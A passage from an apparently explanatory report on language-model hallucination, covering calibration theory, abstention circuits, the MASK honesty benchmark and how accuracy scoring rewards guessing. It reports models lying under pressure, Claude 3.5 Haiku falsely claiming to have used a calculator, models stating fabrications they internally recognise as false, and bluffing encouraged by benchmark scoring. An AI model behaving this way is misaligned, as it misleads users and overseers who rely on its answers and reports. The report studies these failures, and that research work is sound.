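They then fine-tuned four small language models, two from the T5 family and two from GPT-2, on invented biographies. More repetition again meant fewer false statements. They also tried to worsen calibration on purpose by repeating 5% of the training examples ten times towards the end of training, with a singleton rate of about 28%. Hallucination in the smallest T5 model fell by roughly 40%, as the theorem allows when miscalibration rises. In the GPT-2 models, however, late repetition increased hallucination, while repetition at the start reduced it by 8–10%.

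The 40% reduction doesn't help someone asking about an unfamiliar subject, because the model trained on repeated biographies had mostly learned to stay on familiar ones. Miao and Kearns measured the reduction on text that the models generated without being asked anything in particular. A model that has seen some biographies many times tends to write about those people, so it writes less often about facts it barely knows. When Miao and Kearns asked for specific details, the model's accuracy was about the same as before the repetition, while a model trained without the repetition kept improving.

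These are also small, old models trained on synthetic data. The experiments support the proposed mechanism but don't measure how often a large base model hallucinates. Calculating a bound for such a model would require the singleton rate for each kind of fact in its training text. Developers often remove duplicate documents before training, which could turn some repeated facts into singletons.

In *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026) used more recent open models to examine whether the unseen statements could also include correct ones. They trained models from two families on chemical formulas and DNA sequences, varying the singleton rate, and tested whether the models could produce correct answers that became public only after the training data ended. More singletons led to more such discoveries. The effect weakened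 when repeated training made calibration worse, as the same theory would predict.

Uzunoglu and colleagues' explanation relaxes an assumption in Kalai and Vempala's proof, that all unseen statements are equally likely to be true. Since false statements vastly outnumber true ones, a model's new statements would almost never be correct under that assumption. But in science, some untested ideas are much more plausible than others. If half of the plausible ideas are true, a model proposing them should make about one discovery for every false statement, and if a tenth are true, about one for every nine. Repeating facts in the training data until few appear only once could then reduce discoveries along with hallucinations. Uzunoglu and colleagues measured discoveries but not false statements, so their experiments support the theorem only indirectly.

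### Calibration before and after post-training

The best-known evidence that base models are calibrated is a pair of plots from OpenAI's 2023 report on GPT-4. OpenAI gave the model multiple-choice questions and compared the probability it put on each option with how often that option was correct. The two matched closely for the base model, but no longer did after reinforcement learning. Kalai and Vempala reprinted the plots and, in line with their theory, interpreted them as evidence that post-training trades calibration for fewer hallucinations.

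The plots are less direct evidence than that reading implies, as Kalai and Vempala partly acknowledge. They concern a choice among four letters and don't measure hallucination, whereas the theorem concerns the probability of whole statements. The theorem implies that a model that lacks many facts can avoid errors only if it is miscalibrated. It doesn't imply that a miscalibrated model makes fewer errors, because a model can also lose its calibration by becoming too sure of its answers.

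More recent work suggests that this often happens. *Calibrated Language Models and How to Find Them with Label Smoothing* (2025) compares open models before and after instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches them to follow requests. Tuning made them overconfident on a standard multiple-choice benchmark, whichever tuning dataset the developers had used.

*Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) comes closer to what the theorem requires, because it measures calibration over the meaning of answers instead of their exact wording. It covers models of up to 72 billion parameters (adjustable connection strengths). Nearly all the base models were well calibrated when they answered directly, including those with a billion parameters or fewer. Post-training could destroy this calibration, and so could reasoning at length before answering a mathematics question, even in a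 base model. The GPT-4 result, at least in the first plot, was therefore not unique to one company's model.

### Whether hallucination is inevitable

Kalai and Vempala's theorem applies to calibrated models, and post-training can change a model's calibration. They therefore warn against concluding that language models can never stop hallucinating, an idea their paper's title has encouraged. *Innovation* (2026) separates the claim that a model will hallucinate at all from the claim that it will do so at a particular rate. The first can be true even if the rate is too low to matter.

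The strongest claims that false statements are inevitable come from the theory of computation. In *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale*, Mohsin, Umer and colleagues (2025) use a technique called diagonalisation. They list every possible model and every possible input, then define the "truth" so that it differs from the first model's answer on the first input, the second model's answer on the second input, and so on. Every model on the list is therefore wrong on at least one input. They also use Turing's proof that no program can determine, for every program and input, whether that program will eventually stop. Any model given this task must be wrong in infinitely many cases.

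Both arguments depend on forcing the model to answer. In the first, any reply that differs from the specified one counts as a hallucination, including "I don't know". In the second, the model can output only "stops" or "doesn't stop". Mohsin and colleagues recognise that a model could refuse, but object that this would reveal its incompleteness. It would, but an admission of ignorance is not a plausible false statement. Their diagonal "truth" is also constructed artificially around the models' answers, and has no obvious connection with birthdays or court cases.

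*Hallucinations are inevitable but can be made statistically negligible* (2025) offers a reply that does not rely on abstention. A model may be wrong on infinitely many inputs, but users may hardly ever type any of them. The paper proves that enough suitable training data can make the probability of a hallucination arbitrarily small, although the amount needed may be enormous.

OpenAI's preprint gives a simple counterexample to the claim that all language models must hallucinate. The system looks up stored answers to a fixed set of questions, such as the chemical symbol for gold, uses a calculator for sums such as 3 + 8, and says "I don't know" to everything else. The preprint concludes that hallucinations are inevitable only for base models. Strictly speaking, even a base model could avoid them if it did not learn its training distribution, but then pretraining would have failed.

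The counterexample settles the question of principle, but the system it describes would make a poor general assistant. *Hallucination, abstention, and computable inseparability* (2026) frames the practical question better, as how many inputs a system can be guaranteed to answer correctly, since any system can avoid hallucination by declining everything. A similar tension arises when a system must keep producing text and cannot abstain. In the abstract setting of *Hallucination Rates in Language Generation* (2026), an algorithm sees examples from an unknown language and must generate more. For some collections of languages, there is a minimum rate of hallucination, however narrow a range of output one accepts.

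These theorems therefore show only that a system's knowledge is inevitably limited. A system facing open-ended questions will meet some that it can't answer correctly, and it must either decline them or get them wrong. Pretraining pushes it towards answering as often as its training text does. The theorems don't rule out a later stage of training teaching it to decline more often.

### Why the errors survive

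Post-training is supposed to do that. Santosh Vempala, who worked on the OpenAI analysis, said in a December 2025 talk that post-training could in principle reduce hallucination to zero. The theorem allows this, because a model that declines to answer whenever it lacks a fact has a large δ and therefore no minimum error rate.

*Why Language Models Hallucinate* reports a test from May 2025 in which DeepSeek-V3 was asked for Adam Kalai's birthday and told to give the date only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, but the correct date is in autumn. The paper's singleton theorem explains why a base model would fill in a plausible date after a name, but not why a model later trained to follow instructions would do the same when told not to guess.

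The model may have been unable to tell that it didn't know the date, or it may have had some signal of its ignorance but been given no reason in training to act on it. The mathematics of pretraining is compatible with either possibility. Kalai and his co-authors mostly blame scoring that never rewards "I don't know", so that claim needs separate evidence.

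## Whether the model had the right answer when it gave a wrong one

DeepSeek-V3 had probably never learned Adam Kalai's birthday when it gave a wrong date. In other cases, a model gives a false answer even though it has the right one, and the user sees the same confident sentence either way. Whether the model had the right answer needs checking before anyone blames training or scoring, because the two kinds of error have different causes and remedies.

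A model may give a wrong answer because it lacks a fact that more data or a web search could supply. It may also misjudge whether it has the fact, and so answer when it should abstain. Or it may have the right answer and state something else, in which case more facts would not help. These causes can overlap. A model that invents a birthday, for example, both lacks the date and fails to abstain. The survey *AI Deception* attributes hallucination to a lack of capability, but that explanation applies only if the model could not have done better.

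### Ways of finding out what a model knows

The simplest method is to ask the same question several times. DeepSeek-V3 gave three different dates for the same birthday, which suggests that it had no stored date to repeat. A refinement called *semantic entropy* groups the answers by meaning and measures how widely they vary. But a model can repeat the same mistake, such as a common misconception, so consistent answers do not show that it had the right answer.

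Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared several ways of telling answerable questions from unanswerable ones in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*. When given one question of each kind, semantic entropy, which relies on repeated sampling, ranked the pair correctly about 53% of the time on average, barely better than chance. A small classifier that read the models' internal activity was correct 86% of the time. Some of the unanswerable questions have no definite answer for anyone, so the comparison may understate how well repeated sampling works for facts that a model never learned.

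One can also ask the model how likely its answer is to be true. This is easy, but Shi and colleagues note that studies keep finding systematic overconfidence. The stated probability is also an output, so post-training can distort it along with the answer.

Researchers can instead examine the model's *activations*, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. In a 2025 article in Anthropic's online journal, Transformer Circuits Thread, researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku a problem involving the cosine of 23,423. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none. The researchers found no sign of a real calculation in its activations, but they could not rule out that their method had missed one.

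In September 2026, Anthropic described a tool that translates activations into ordinary language. In some transcripts, Claude Mythos 5.1 made up a claim while its translated activations represented that claim as a fabrication. Most of these transcripts came from an early version of the model, and monitoring had already flagged them as concerning, so they don't show how often this happens. A correct answer inside the model also doesn't prove that it gave the wrong one strategically. Shi and colleagues expect that a model may encode the truth even when its false output is only a side effect of training.

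### MASK: comparing neutral answers with answers under pressure

Another approach is to ask the model a question neutrally, then ask it again under pressure to answer falsely. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) does this with 1,500 human-written examples, of which 1,000 are public. Each concerns a checkable claim, such as whether the US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%. The pressure might come from the model's role as a company spokesperson or from a half-written article that already contains a falsehood.

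The neutral answers establish what Ren and colleagues call the model's belief. They put the question three times and, for yes-or-no claims, add two related questions. If the answers are inconsistent, they record no belief. Another language model then extracts the claim from each answer, and a program makes two comparisons:

- *Accuracy* is whether the belief matches the facts.
- *Honesty* is whether the answer under pressure matches the belief.

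A model that sincerely repeats a misconception is therefore inaccurate but honest.

Of the models in the paper's main ranking, Grok 2 lied most often, in 63.0% of examples, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet least often, in 26.6%. GPT-4o lied in 44.5%. Ren and colleagues labelled 150 examples by hand, and their labels matched the automatic verdicts in 86.4% of them. They also took GPT-4o out of its role and asked whether it had lied in its earlier answers. Its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time.

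Across 27 models, those trained with more computing power were more accurate (a rank correlation of 0.87) but less honest (−0.60). This suggests that more knowledgeable models are not necessarily more honest. But the honesty correlation may exaggerate the decline, because larger models also answer neutral prompts more consistently. A model with no consistent belief cannot lie by this definition, so smaller models have fewer chances to lie.

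Some later models do much better. On Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard, which uses the 500 unpublished examples, Claude Sonnet 4 with reasoning switched on scores 95.3% for honesty, and the top score is 96.3%. The score is the share of responses that are not lies, so it includes evasions and cases where the model has no clear belief. Those make up roughly 25–35% of responses across models, so a model can score 96% and still leave many questions without an honest answer.

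Developers now train for this kind of honesty. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports that such training reduces deception, which the company measures with MASK. But the forum post *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* reports that Grok Code Fast 1, an earlier xAI model for programmers, had a dishonesty rate of 71.9%, above xAI's own limit of 50%. xAI had already stated in the model's documentation that it did not expect people to use the model widely as a general assistant.

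Newer models are not always more honest either. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 scored lower on MASK than the Claude models released since Mythos Preview. It was more willing to write that the moon landing was faked or that aliens built the pyramids when the operator's instructions called for it. In its written reasoning, the model identified the claims as false but called the requested response "low-harm", so missing knowledge cannot explain these answers.

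### Lying, playing a part and changing one's mind

A model can contradict its neutral answer without lying. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) discusses a MASK prompt that casts the model as a Secret Service agent guarding documents beneath the White House. The President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro assured him that everything was secure, but it also wrote "I snap to attention" and described its own steady voice. It seems to have treated the prompt as a request for fiction.

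Smith and colleagues asked several Google models whether they would expect to see MASK prompts in real use. Larger, newer models generally found most categories much less plausible than prompts from real applications. The question itself may have made the models suspicious. But after answering MASK prompts, Gemini almost always dropped its assigned identity when told to stop role-playing.

A prompt can also change what the model treats as true. When Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a rival company's model, they found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to "pretend you are Qwen" did not have the same effect. They think the plain statement may have changed the model's belief about itself, in which case its false answer was sincere.

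Other false answers may come from following instructions too literally. When told that a correct answer would help the user build a biological weapon, and that it must reply with a single letter, Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was trying to disrupt the user's plan. It knowingly gave a wrong answer but was hardly trying to deceive anyone.

This matters for MASK because some of its prompts explicitly ask the model to take a false position. Scale Labs puts the share at 15–25% in most categories and about half in the disinformation category. Post-training rewards models for following instructions, so some of the lying that MASK measures may come from following the prompt. Such lying would still result from what training rewards, but it would not be evidence that the model had a deceptive aim of its own.

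It is also unclear how far MASK scores predict behaviour elsewhere. *Lies We Can See* (2026) compared 12 models' MASK scores with how often they won as the impostor in a social deduction game. More honest models won slightly less often, but the correlation was weak (−0.16) and could easily be due to chance. Winning also takes skill, so even a strong correlation would have been hard to interpret.

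Experiments that change the model give better evidence that it had the right answer. *Resisting Harmful Instructions through Training-Free Weight Editing* (2026) describes an edit to selected weights in Llama 3.1 8B. On 100 questions that were not used to design the edit, each with an instruction to lie, the edit raised correct answers from 32% to 92%. An equally large random edit barely changed the rate of false claims. The selected edit could hardly have taught the model those facts, so the model must already have had most of them.

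*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports a similar effect from adjusting activations while the model runs. The best version raised Llama 3.3 70B's MASK score from 53.6% to 81.2%. The gains were largest where the model had learned the relevant facts or had them in the prompt.

### A switch that responds to familiar names

A model can invent a fact without being pressured to. Anthropic's 2025 article examined what determines whether Claude 3.5 Haiku answers an ordinary question. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" outside a conversation, the model continued with "Pickleball". When a user asked the same thing in a chat, the model apologised and said it had no definite record of such a person.

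The researchers traced this caution to "can't answer" *features*, activation patterns they could match to a recognisable meaning. Any conversation with the assistant tends to switch these features on, so the model declines by default. Other features respond to familiar people and topics, and suppress the "can't answer" features. Michael Jordan's name activates the features for familiar people, and the model answers "Basketball".

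To test this account, the researchers strengthened or weakened the features directly:

| Question about | Change to the features | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Michael Batkin | Strengthen "known answer" | The model named an apparently random sport, in some cases chess. |
| Michael Jordan | Weaken "known answer" | The model sometimes gave an uncertain reply, such as "Hypothetical". |
| Michael Jordan | Strengthen "unknown name" | This was not enough to make the model decline. |

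The last result did not fit the researchers' expectations. The changes also had to be large compared with normal activity, and the researchers concluded that they had found only part of the mechanism.

The same circuit helps explain a real error. When asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, the model named a famous paper on image recognition that he did not write. His name had weakly activated the "known answer" features, even though the model had no correct title to give. When the researchers suppressed those features strongly enough, the model declined to answer. For Josh Batson, a less famous researcher, the model answered that it did not know of a paper until they activated the same features, and then it invented one.

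In Karpathy's case, therefore, the model misjudged what it knew. The switch responded partly to whether the model recognised his name, which is different from knowing what he has written.

### A signal to abstain that is too weak

Nguyen and colleagues looked for a more general mechanism in ten open models from five families. They used questions with no definite answer, passages that did not contain the answer, and problems from which they had removed a necessary document. Just before a model replies, it has a score for every possible first token. They subtracted the best score for a token that begins an abstention, z_a, from the best score for any other token, z_c:

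Δ = z_c − z_a.

If this margin is zero or more, the model leans towards answering. The margin's sign matched what the model then did 97.6% of the time.

When one answerable and one unanswerable question are picked at random, the answerable one has the higher margin about 81% of the time. The models therefore had some information about which questions they could not answer. Even so, the margin favoured answering for 27% of the unanswerable questions, ranging from 11% to 41% across models.

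Nguyen and colleagues then found the parts of each network that most affected the margin, typically about 5% of those they examined. Parts that promote answering tended to act in earlier layers, and parts that promote abstention came later, often too weakly to reverse the decision. Moderately amplifying either group reduced one error but increased the other:

| Change to the network | Abstains on an answerable question | Answers an unanswerable question |
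|---|---:|---:|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% |
| Amplify parts that promote answering | 21.0% | 41.8% |
| Amplify parts that promote abstention | 41.5% | 19.7% |

Extreme amplification had less symmetrical effects. Multiplying the output of the answer-promoting parts by ten nearly eliminated unnecessary abstentions, but even multiplying the output of the abstention-promoting parts by a thousand did not eliminate unsupported answers.

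Removing the abstention-promoting parts made the models answer more often, as expected. But removing the answer-promoting parts also made them answer more often, and made them worse at telling the two kinds of question apart, so those parts evidently do more than promote answering.

Finally, the team trained a small classifier to decide from the circuit whether the model should answer. It was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points better than the models' own margins. Most of the gain came from fewer unnecessary abstentions, which fell to 12.7%. If the test contained equal numbers of both kinds of question, unsupported answers fell only to about 25%. The networks held more useful information than their final decisions reflected, but using it did not prevent most of the unsupported answers.

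### What a misfiring circuit shows

Nguyen and colleagues call these errors a failure of control, not of knowledge. This describes how the errors happen, but not why training produced a circuit that makes them. The switch in Claude 3.5 Haiku has at least two sources, since Anthropic's researchers attribute the model's guessing to pretraining and the assistant's caution to later training against guessing.

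The Karpathy error looks like an accident of generalisation. Models usually have some information about people whose names they recognise, so a network could easily learn to treat a familiar name as a sign that it has the answer. But training also determines how familiar a name must be before the network answers instead of abstaining. If training rewards lucky guesses but not abstaining, it may set that threshold too low. A misfiring circuit therefore supports the accident explanation only if scoring did not help set the threshold.

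The experiments suggest that a badly placed threshold for answering is only part of the problem. Moving the threshold would be enough if every answerable question had a higher margin than every unanswerable one, but the two groups overlap. Any threshold will therefore produce some errors unless the model also gets better at recognising which questions it can answer. The misplaced threshold and the poor recognition could each come from the scoring, the training method, or limits on what the network can learn.

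Nguyen and colleagues studied only models that had already gone through post-training, so they could not separate these causes. They also did not study wrong answers to answerable questions, such as when Kalai's birthday is. A more direct test would train copies of one model under different scoring rules and compare their margins. If rewarding abstention lowered the margins about equally for all questions, the scoring would have helped to set the switch. If it lowered them mainly for questions the model could not answer, the scoring would also have affected how well the model distinguished those questions from ones it could answer. If the margins hardly changed, the accident explanation would be more plausible.

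## How test scoring rewards guessing

Under *accuracy scoring*, a correct answer earns one point, while a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns nothing. Guessing can therefore raise an unsure model's score but cannot lower it.

### Why abstaining is never the best reply

If a model has no information about someone's birthday, it has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point by guessing a date and no chance by abstaining. Over 3,650 such questions, a model that always guesses would earn about 10 points on average and make about 3,640 false statements, while a model that always abstains would earn no points.

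Kalai and colleagues prove the general case. They assume a finite number of possible replies and a grader that accepts at least one of them but never accepts an abstention. Even if the model can't identify an accepted reply, it can assign each reply a probability of being accepted. These probabilities must add up to at least 1, so at least one reply has some chance of earning the point. That chance is the reply's expected score, which is always higher than the zero expected from abstaining.

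The proof does not depend on how the model works. OpenAI's 2025 preprint notes that the proof also applies to models that search the web, because guessing still raises the expected score whenever the search leaves the answer uncertain.

The proof doesn't apply to tests in which "I don't know" can be the correct answer. One question in the Bias Benchmark for QA describes a Christian and a Muslim fleeing the scene of a bombing, and asks who probably planted the bomb. The correct answer is that nobody can tell from the description. But such questions test whether a model notices that nobody has the information needed to answer. A model gets no credit on them for admitting it doesn't know something other people do.

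Grading errors can further increase the reward for bluffing. Many benchmarks use a language model to compare answers with a reference answer, and these graders sometimes mark long wrong answers as correct, even in mathematics.

### How large a penalty makes abstaining worthwhile

Suppose a wrong answer costs L points, while a correct answer still earns one and an abstention none. If the model's answer has probability p of being right, its expected score from answering is

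p − L(1 − p).

This is above zero only when p is greater than

t = L/(1 + L),

which is the *correctness threshold*. Accuracy scoring is the case where L is zero, so its threshold is zero too. The table shows what a model should do when it is 30% sure of its answer.

| Penalty L | Threshold t | Expected score from answering | Better reply |
|---:|---:|---:|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0.30 | Answer |
| 1 | 50% | 0.30 − 0.70 = −0.40 | Abstain |
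| 3 | 75% | 0.30 − 2.10 = −1.80 | Abstain |
| 9 | 90% | 0.30 − 6.30 = −6.00 | Abstain |

For this model, guessing scores better than abstaining only if the penalty for an error is below 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43 points, so a half-point penalty would be enough to make it abstain.

OpenAI's preprint mistakenly lists a penalty of 2 for the 75% threshold. Its formula gives 3, as does the version in *Nature*. A penalty of 2 would put the threshold at 67%.

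A test can create the same incentive without negative marks by giving t points for abstaining, one for a correct answer and none for an error. If t is 0.75, the model in the table would score 0.30 on average by answering and 0.75 by abstaining. Subtracting t from every score and dividing by 1 − t converts this scale into the one with negative marks, so both rank models in the same order.

Some human exams already penalize wrong answers and say so in their instructions, so candidates can work out when a guess is worthwhile. The preprint lists India's JEE, NEET and GATE entrance exams, the American AMC mathematics competitions, and earlier versions of the SAT, AP and GRE. A small penalty discourages only blind guessing. On a question with five options, losing a quarter of a point for a wrong answer makes guessing worthwhile only above a 20% chance of being right, which is the chance a blind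 guess has. A candidate who can rule out one option has a 25% chance and should guess. Raising the threshold to 75% would take a penalty twelve times as large.

No single penalty for wrong answers suits every use. Kalai and colleagues note that inventing the meaning of an acronym does less harm than misstating the capacity of a lift, and that overstating the capacity is worse than making a small mistake while helping a student. They cite a net score from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Opus 4.6 that subtracts one point for each error, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 50%. OpenAI's Model Spec, which describes how the company wants its models to behave, ranks a correct answer above no answer and no answer above a wrong one, without specifying the size of the gaps. Accuracy scoring conflicts even with this ranking, because it gives no answer and a wrong answer the same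 score.

### Two OpenAI models on the same test

The scoring rule can determine which of two models looks better. Kalai and colleagues tested GPT-5-mini (a smaller version of GPT-5) and the older o4-mini on SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions.

| Outcome | GPT-5-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---:|---:|
| Correct | 16.0% | 20.6% |
| Wrong | 20.8% | 76.8% |
| No answer | 63.2% | 2.6% |

OpenAI had published slightly different figures in September 2025. In those figures, the small GPT-5 model answered 22% of questions correctly, got 26% wrong and abstained on 52%, while o4-mini answered 24% correctly, got 75% wrong and abstained on 1%.

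o4-mini has higher accuracy than GPT-5-mini in both sets of results. In the later run, it gave 4.6 more correct answers per hundred questions but 56 more wrong ones. If a correct answer earns one point, GPT-5-mini therefore scores higher whenever a wrong answer loses more than about 0.08 points (4.6/56). On the earlier figures, a penalty of 0.04 points would be enough. Ranking o4-mini higher makes sense only if a wrong answer does almost no harm.

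GPT-5-mini's lower accuracy in the ordinary test seems to have come from caution. These are different models, so o4-mini's lead could in principle reflect better knowledge, but that seems unlikely because GPT-5-mini came out slightly ahead when the questions included an instruction to guess when unsure.

A penalised score can also mislead if people read it alone. With a penalty of 1, GPT-5-mini scores −4.8 points per hundred questions and o4-mini scores −56.2. A program that answers "I don't know" to everything scores zero and beats them both, despite being useless. Publishing all three percentages avoids this problem and lets readers apply the penalty that fits their use.

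### The survey of ten benchmarks

Kalai and colleagues examined four popular leaderboards in June 2025 to find out how common accuracy scoring is among influential tests. Two of them, HELM Capabilities and the Open LLM Leaderboard, combine existing benchmarks. HELM Capabilities uses five and the Open LLM Leaderboard uses six, with three appearing on both. The other two leaderboards cover one benchmark each, SWE-bench and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), for a total of ten different benchmarks.

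| Benchmark | Subject | Scoring | Credit for "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA | Graduate-level science | Multiple choice | None |
| MMLU-Pro | Many academic subjects | Multiple choice | None |
| IFEval | Following instructions | Automatic pass/fail checks | None |
| Omni-MATH | Olympiad mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| WildBench | Real users' requests | Ten-point scale, graded by a model | Partial |
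| BIG-Bench Hard | 23 varied tasks | Multiple choice or exact match | None |
| MATH, level 5 | Competition mathematics | Match with the reference answer | None |
| MuSR | Reasoning in several steps | Multiple choice | None |
| SWE-bench | Repairing real software | The repair passes tests | None |
| HLE | Expert questions in dozens of fields | Multiple choice or match with the reference answer | None |

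Nine of the ten benchmarks use right-or-wrong grading. The exception, WildBench, may encourage guessing even more. Its instructions give 3 or 4 points to a reply that doesn't help the user solve the problem, which probably includes "I don't know", and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with some factual errors or hallucinations. A reply with errors can therefore score higher than an abstention, whereas right-or-wrong grading gives both the same score.

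The sample is small and favours well-known tests, which suits the argument because the argument is about the scores that developers most want to raise. HELM as a whole contains hundreds of tests, a fraction of which accept "I don't know". The Open LLM Leaderboard stopped updating in 2025, but Kalai and colleagues kept it because of its past influence. They also noted that Google, OpenAI and Stanford's AI Index had all published results for several of the ten tests.

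The incentive to guess varies among these tests. IFEval tasks, such as writing a summary of more than 300 words with no commas, require little knowledge, so a model has little to guess about. On SWE-bench, a model that told the user it hadn't fixed the bug would get the same zero as one that submitted a fix that didn't work.

HLE also has models state their confidence and reports their calibration error, which was above 70% for most models in mid-2025. But this figure doesn't measure hallucination, since a model that was always right but always claimed 0% confidence would have the worst possible calibration error.

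Even when a benchmark records abstentions, developers may leave them out of their headline results. SimpleQA counts correct answers, errors and abstentions separately, but companies often quote only its accuracy figure, although the benchmark was not meant to be reported that way.

### Whether these benchmarks still matter in late 2026

Several of the ten benchmarks have lost importance because the best models now come close to full marks. Artificial Analysis, an independent testing organisation, combines several benchmarks into its widely followed Intelligence Index. It removed MMLU-Pro from the index in January 2026, VentureBeat reported. In September, Artificial Analysis (2026) also dropped GPQA Diamond, a subset of GPQA, describing it as saturated.

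Developers still report some of the other benchmarks. In June, R&D World (2026) collected results from the companies' launch documents. Claude Mythos 5 scored 95.5% on SWE-bench Verified, a subset of SWE-bench, 80.3% on the harder SWE-bench Pro, and 59.0% on HLE without tools. OpenAI's September launch table for GPT-6 Astra included HLE and even GPQA Diamond, on which the model scored 96.0%, according to the software company Vellum.

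If a model knows the answers to 96% of a test's questions, guessing can add at most four points, though that may still decide the order of closely matched models. On Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a model that knew 59% of the answers could gain up to 41 points by guessing. Accuracy scoring therefore rewards guessing most on the hard tests that developers now compete on.

The newer tests mostly keep the old scoring rule. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* describes the nine benchmarks in version 5.0.1 of the Index, from November 2026. The benchmarks fall into three groups by how a model earns credit.

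| What earns credit | Benchmarks | Share of the Index |
|---|---|---:|
| A correct answer or passing every check, with nothing otherwise | Terminal-Bench-Science, Terminal-Bench 4.0, CritPt v2, HLE-Diamond, GDP.pdf, accuracy on AA-Omniscience | 60% |
| Partly completed work, or work that graders prefer to another model's | AA-Briefcase, FrontierCode 2.0, AutomationBench-AA | 35% |
| A low rate of hallucination | AA-Omniscience | 5% |

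HLE-Diamond, a revised version of HLE, still prompts the model for its confidence, but the stated confidence has no effect on the Index. AutomationBench-AA, which tests office tasks in simulated software, comes closer to penalising errors. A model loses all its credit for a task if it changes something it was supposed to leave alone. Doing nothing also earns zero, so a model gains nothing by declining at the outset, but one that has completed most of a task can lose substantial credit through a careless next step.

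Accuracy scoring counts an unanswered question as a failure, whatever the reason. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* describes tests by the company Vals AI in which another model, Claude Opus 4.8, received the questions that Claude Fable 5 refused. Fable 5 scored 93.18% on GPQA Diamond with this arrangement, but 55.56% when refusals counted as failures. It had refused because of safety rules, not because it was unsure, but an honest "I don't know" would have lowered its score just as much.

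### Products that answer from a customer's documents

Companies choosing a commercial product face the same question about scoring. In *retrieval-augmented generation* (RAG), a system searches a collection of documents and gives what it finds to a language model, which writes the answer. *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (Do Rosario, Younes and Pires, 2026) compared three RAG products, each with the same 1,000 documents, on 1,000 factual questions asked three times each.

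The answers received two scores. *Volume* is ordinary accuracy. *Quality* subtracts a penalty for each error, normally 4 points, which sets the confidence threshold for answering at 80%. The products were not told about either scoring rule.

| Product | Volume | Quality, penalty 1 | Quality, penalty 4 | Quality, penalty 9 | Abstained |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemini | 0.968 | 0.916 | 0.793 | 0.588 | 0.2% |
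| OpenAI | 0.948 | 0.925 | 0.862 | 0.757 | 3.3% |
| CustomGPT.ai | 0.866 | 0.840 | 0.767 | 0.645 | 11.1% |

Gemini led on volume, but OpenAI led on quality at every penalty, and Gemini fell to third at a penalty of 9. The products were almost equally reliable when they answered, with 97.0% to 98.0% of their answers correct. They differed mainly in how often they declined to answer.

Some of the change comes from an extra rule for 18 questions whose answers turned out not to be in the documents. On these, do Rosario and colleagues counted any answer as an error, even a correct one, because a product meant to answer from a customer's documents should have declined. Gemini answered in 53 of the 54 trials and was right in 33 of them. OpenAI answered in 12 and CustomGPT.ai in 9, and each was right in 6.

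The ranking changes less if correct answers from outside the documents count as correct. Gemini then leads OpenAI by 0.938 to 0.929 at a penalty of 1. OpenAI leads Gemini by 0.872 to 0.848 at a penalty of 4, and Gemini is still second at a penalty of 9. So an ordinary penalty reverses the top two places once it reaches about 2, but Gemini falls to third only if correct answers from outside the documents count as errors. Counting them as errors makes sense for a company's private contracts, which the model could not have learned about in training, but less sense for public facts.

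The result is also statistically uncertain. At a penalty of 4, the difference between OpenAI and Gemini just missed the study's threshold for significance, and the difference between Gemini and CustomGPT.ai could easily have arisen by chance. CustomGPT.ai employs Do Rosario and colleagues, though its product did not come first on any of these scores. The instructions also differed, because OpenAI's and Google's products received wording to use when declining and CustomGPT.ai's platform could not accept it. CustomGPT.ai still declined most often.

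Access to documents made far more difference than any product's willingness to decline to answer. The OpenAI model, working without documents, answered more than half the questions wrong, compared with 2–3% for the three products that had them. Better engineering can therefore remove most errors of this kind without any change in scoring. Scoring matters for the remaining questions, which the documents don't settle.

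### Whether a test of knowledge should also test conduct

One could object that the tests are not at fault, because an exam measures what a candidate knows, and what the candidate does when unsure should be tested separately. Penalties for wrong answers can even make knowledge harder to measure, because two models with the same knowledge will score differently if one is more cautious. Accuracy scoring can also detect partial knowledge. If two models both guess, one that is 40% sure of each answer will score higher than one with no idea.

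This defence works only if every model guesses. When some abstain, accuracy depends on caution as well as knowledge, as it did for GPT-5-mini and o4-mini. A test meant to measure knowledge alone should therefore tell every model to make its best guess, and Kalai and colleagues propose such an instruction for tests that don't penalise wrong answers. They accept accuracy as a measure of knowledge when a test states its rule on guessing, but object that most tests don't state one and that developers then treat the result as a general measure of quality.

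Leaving conduct to a separate test is also difficult. OpenAI's preprint compares hallucination with the habit of starting replies with "Certainly". One test is enough to discourage that habit, because dropping the word has almost no effect on a model's other scores. But abstaining lowers a model's score on every test that uses accuracy scoring, so a separate hallucination test has to outweigh all of them. In the November version of the Intelligence Index, a hallucination test worth 5% of the total would have to outweigh accuracy-scored tests worth 60%.

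Users rarely say how sure they want a model to be, so a test that states the penalty for a wrong answer in each question is unlike ordinary use. A test with a hidden penalty could check whether a model judges for itself how much an error would matter, but its designers would first have to agree on how harmful each error is.

A test score has no effect by itself, and OpenAI concedes that evaluations "do not directly cause hallucinations". Developers don't have to release the model with the highest total benchmark score. They could refuse to release a model that makes up too many answers, however many questions it gets right. Accuracy scoring leads to false answers only if developers use the scores to train models or to choose between them.

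## How benchmark scores shape the models that are built

Developers can let a benchmark influence a model at several stages, from its training to the choice of which version to release.

### From a score to a model

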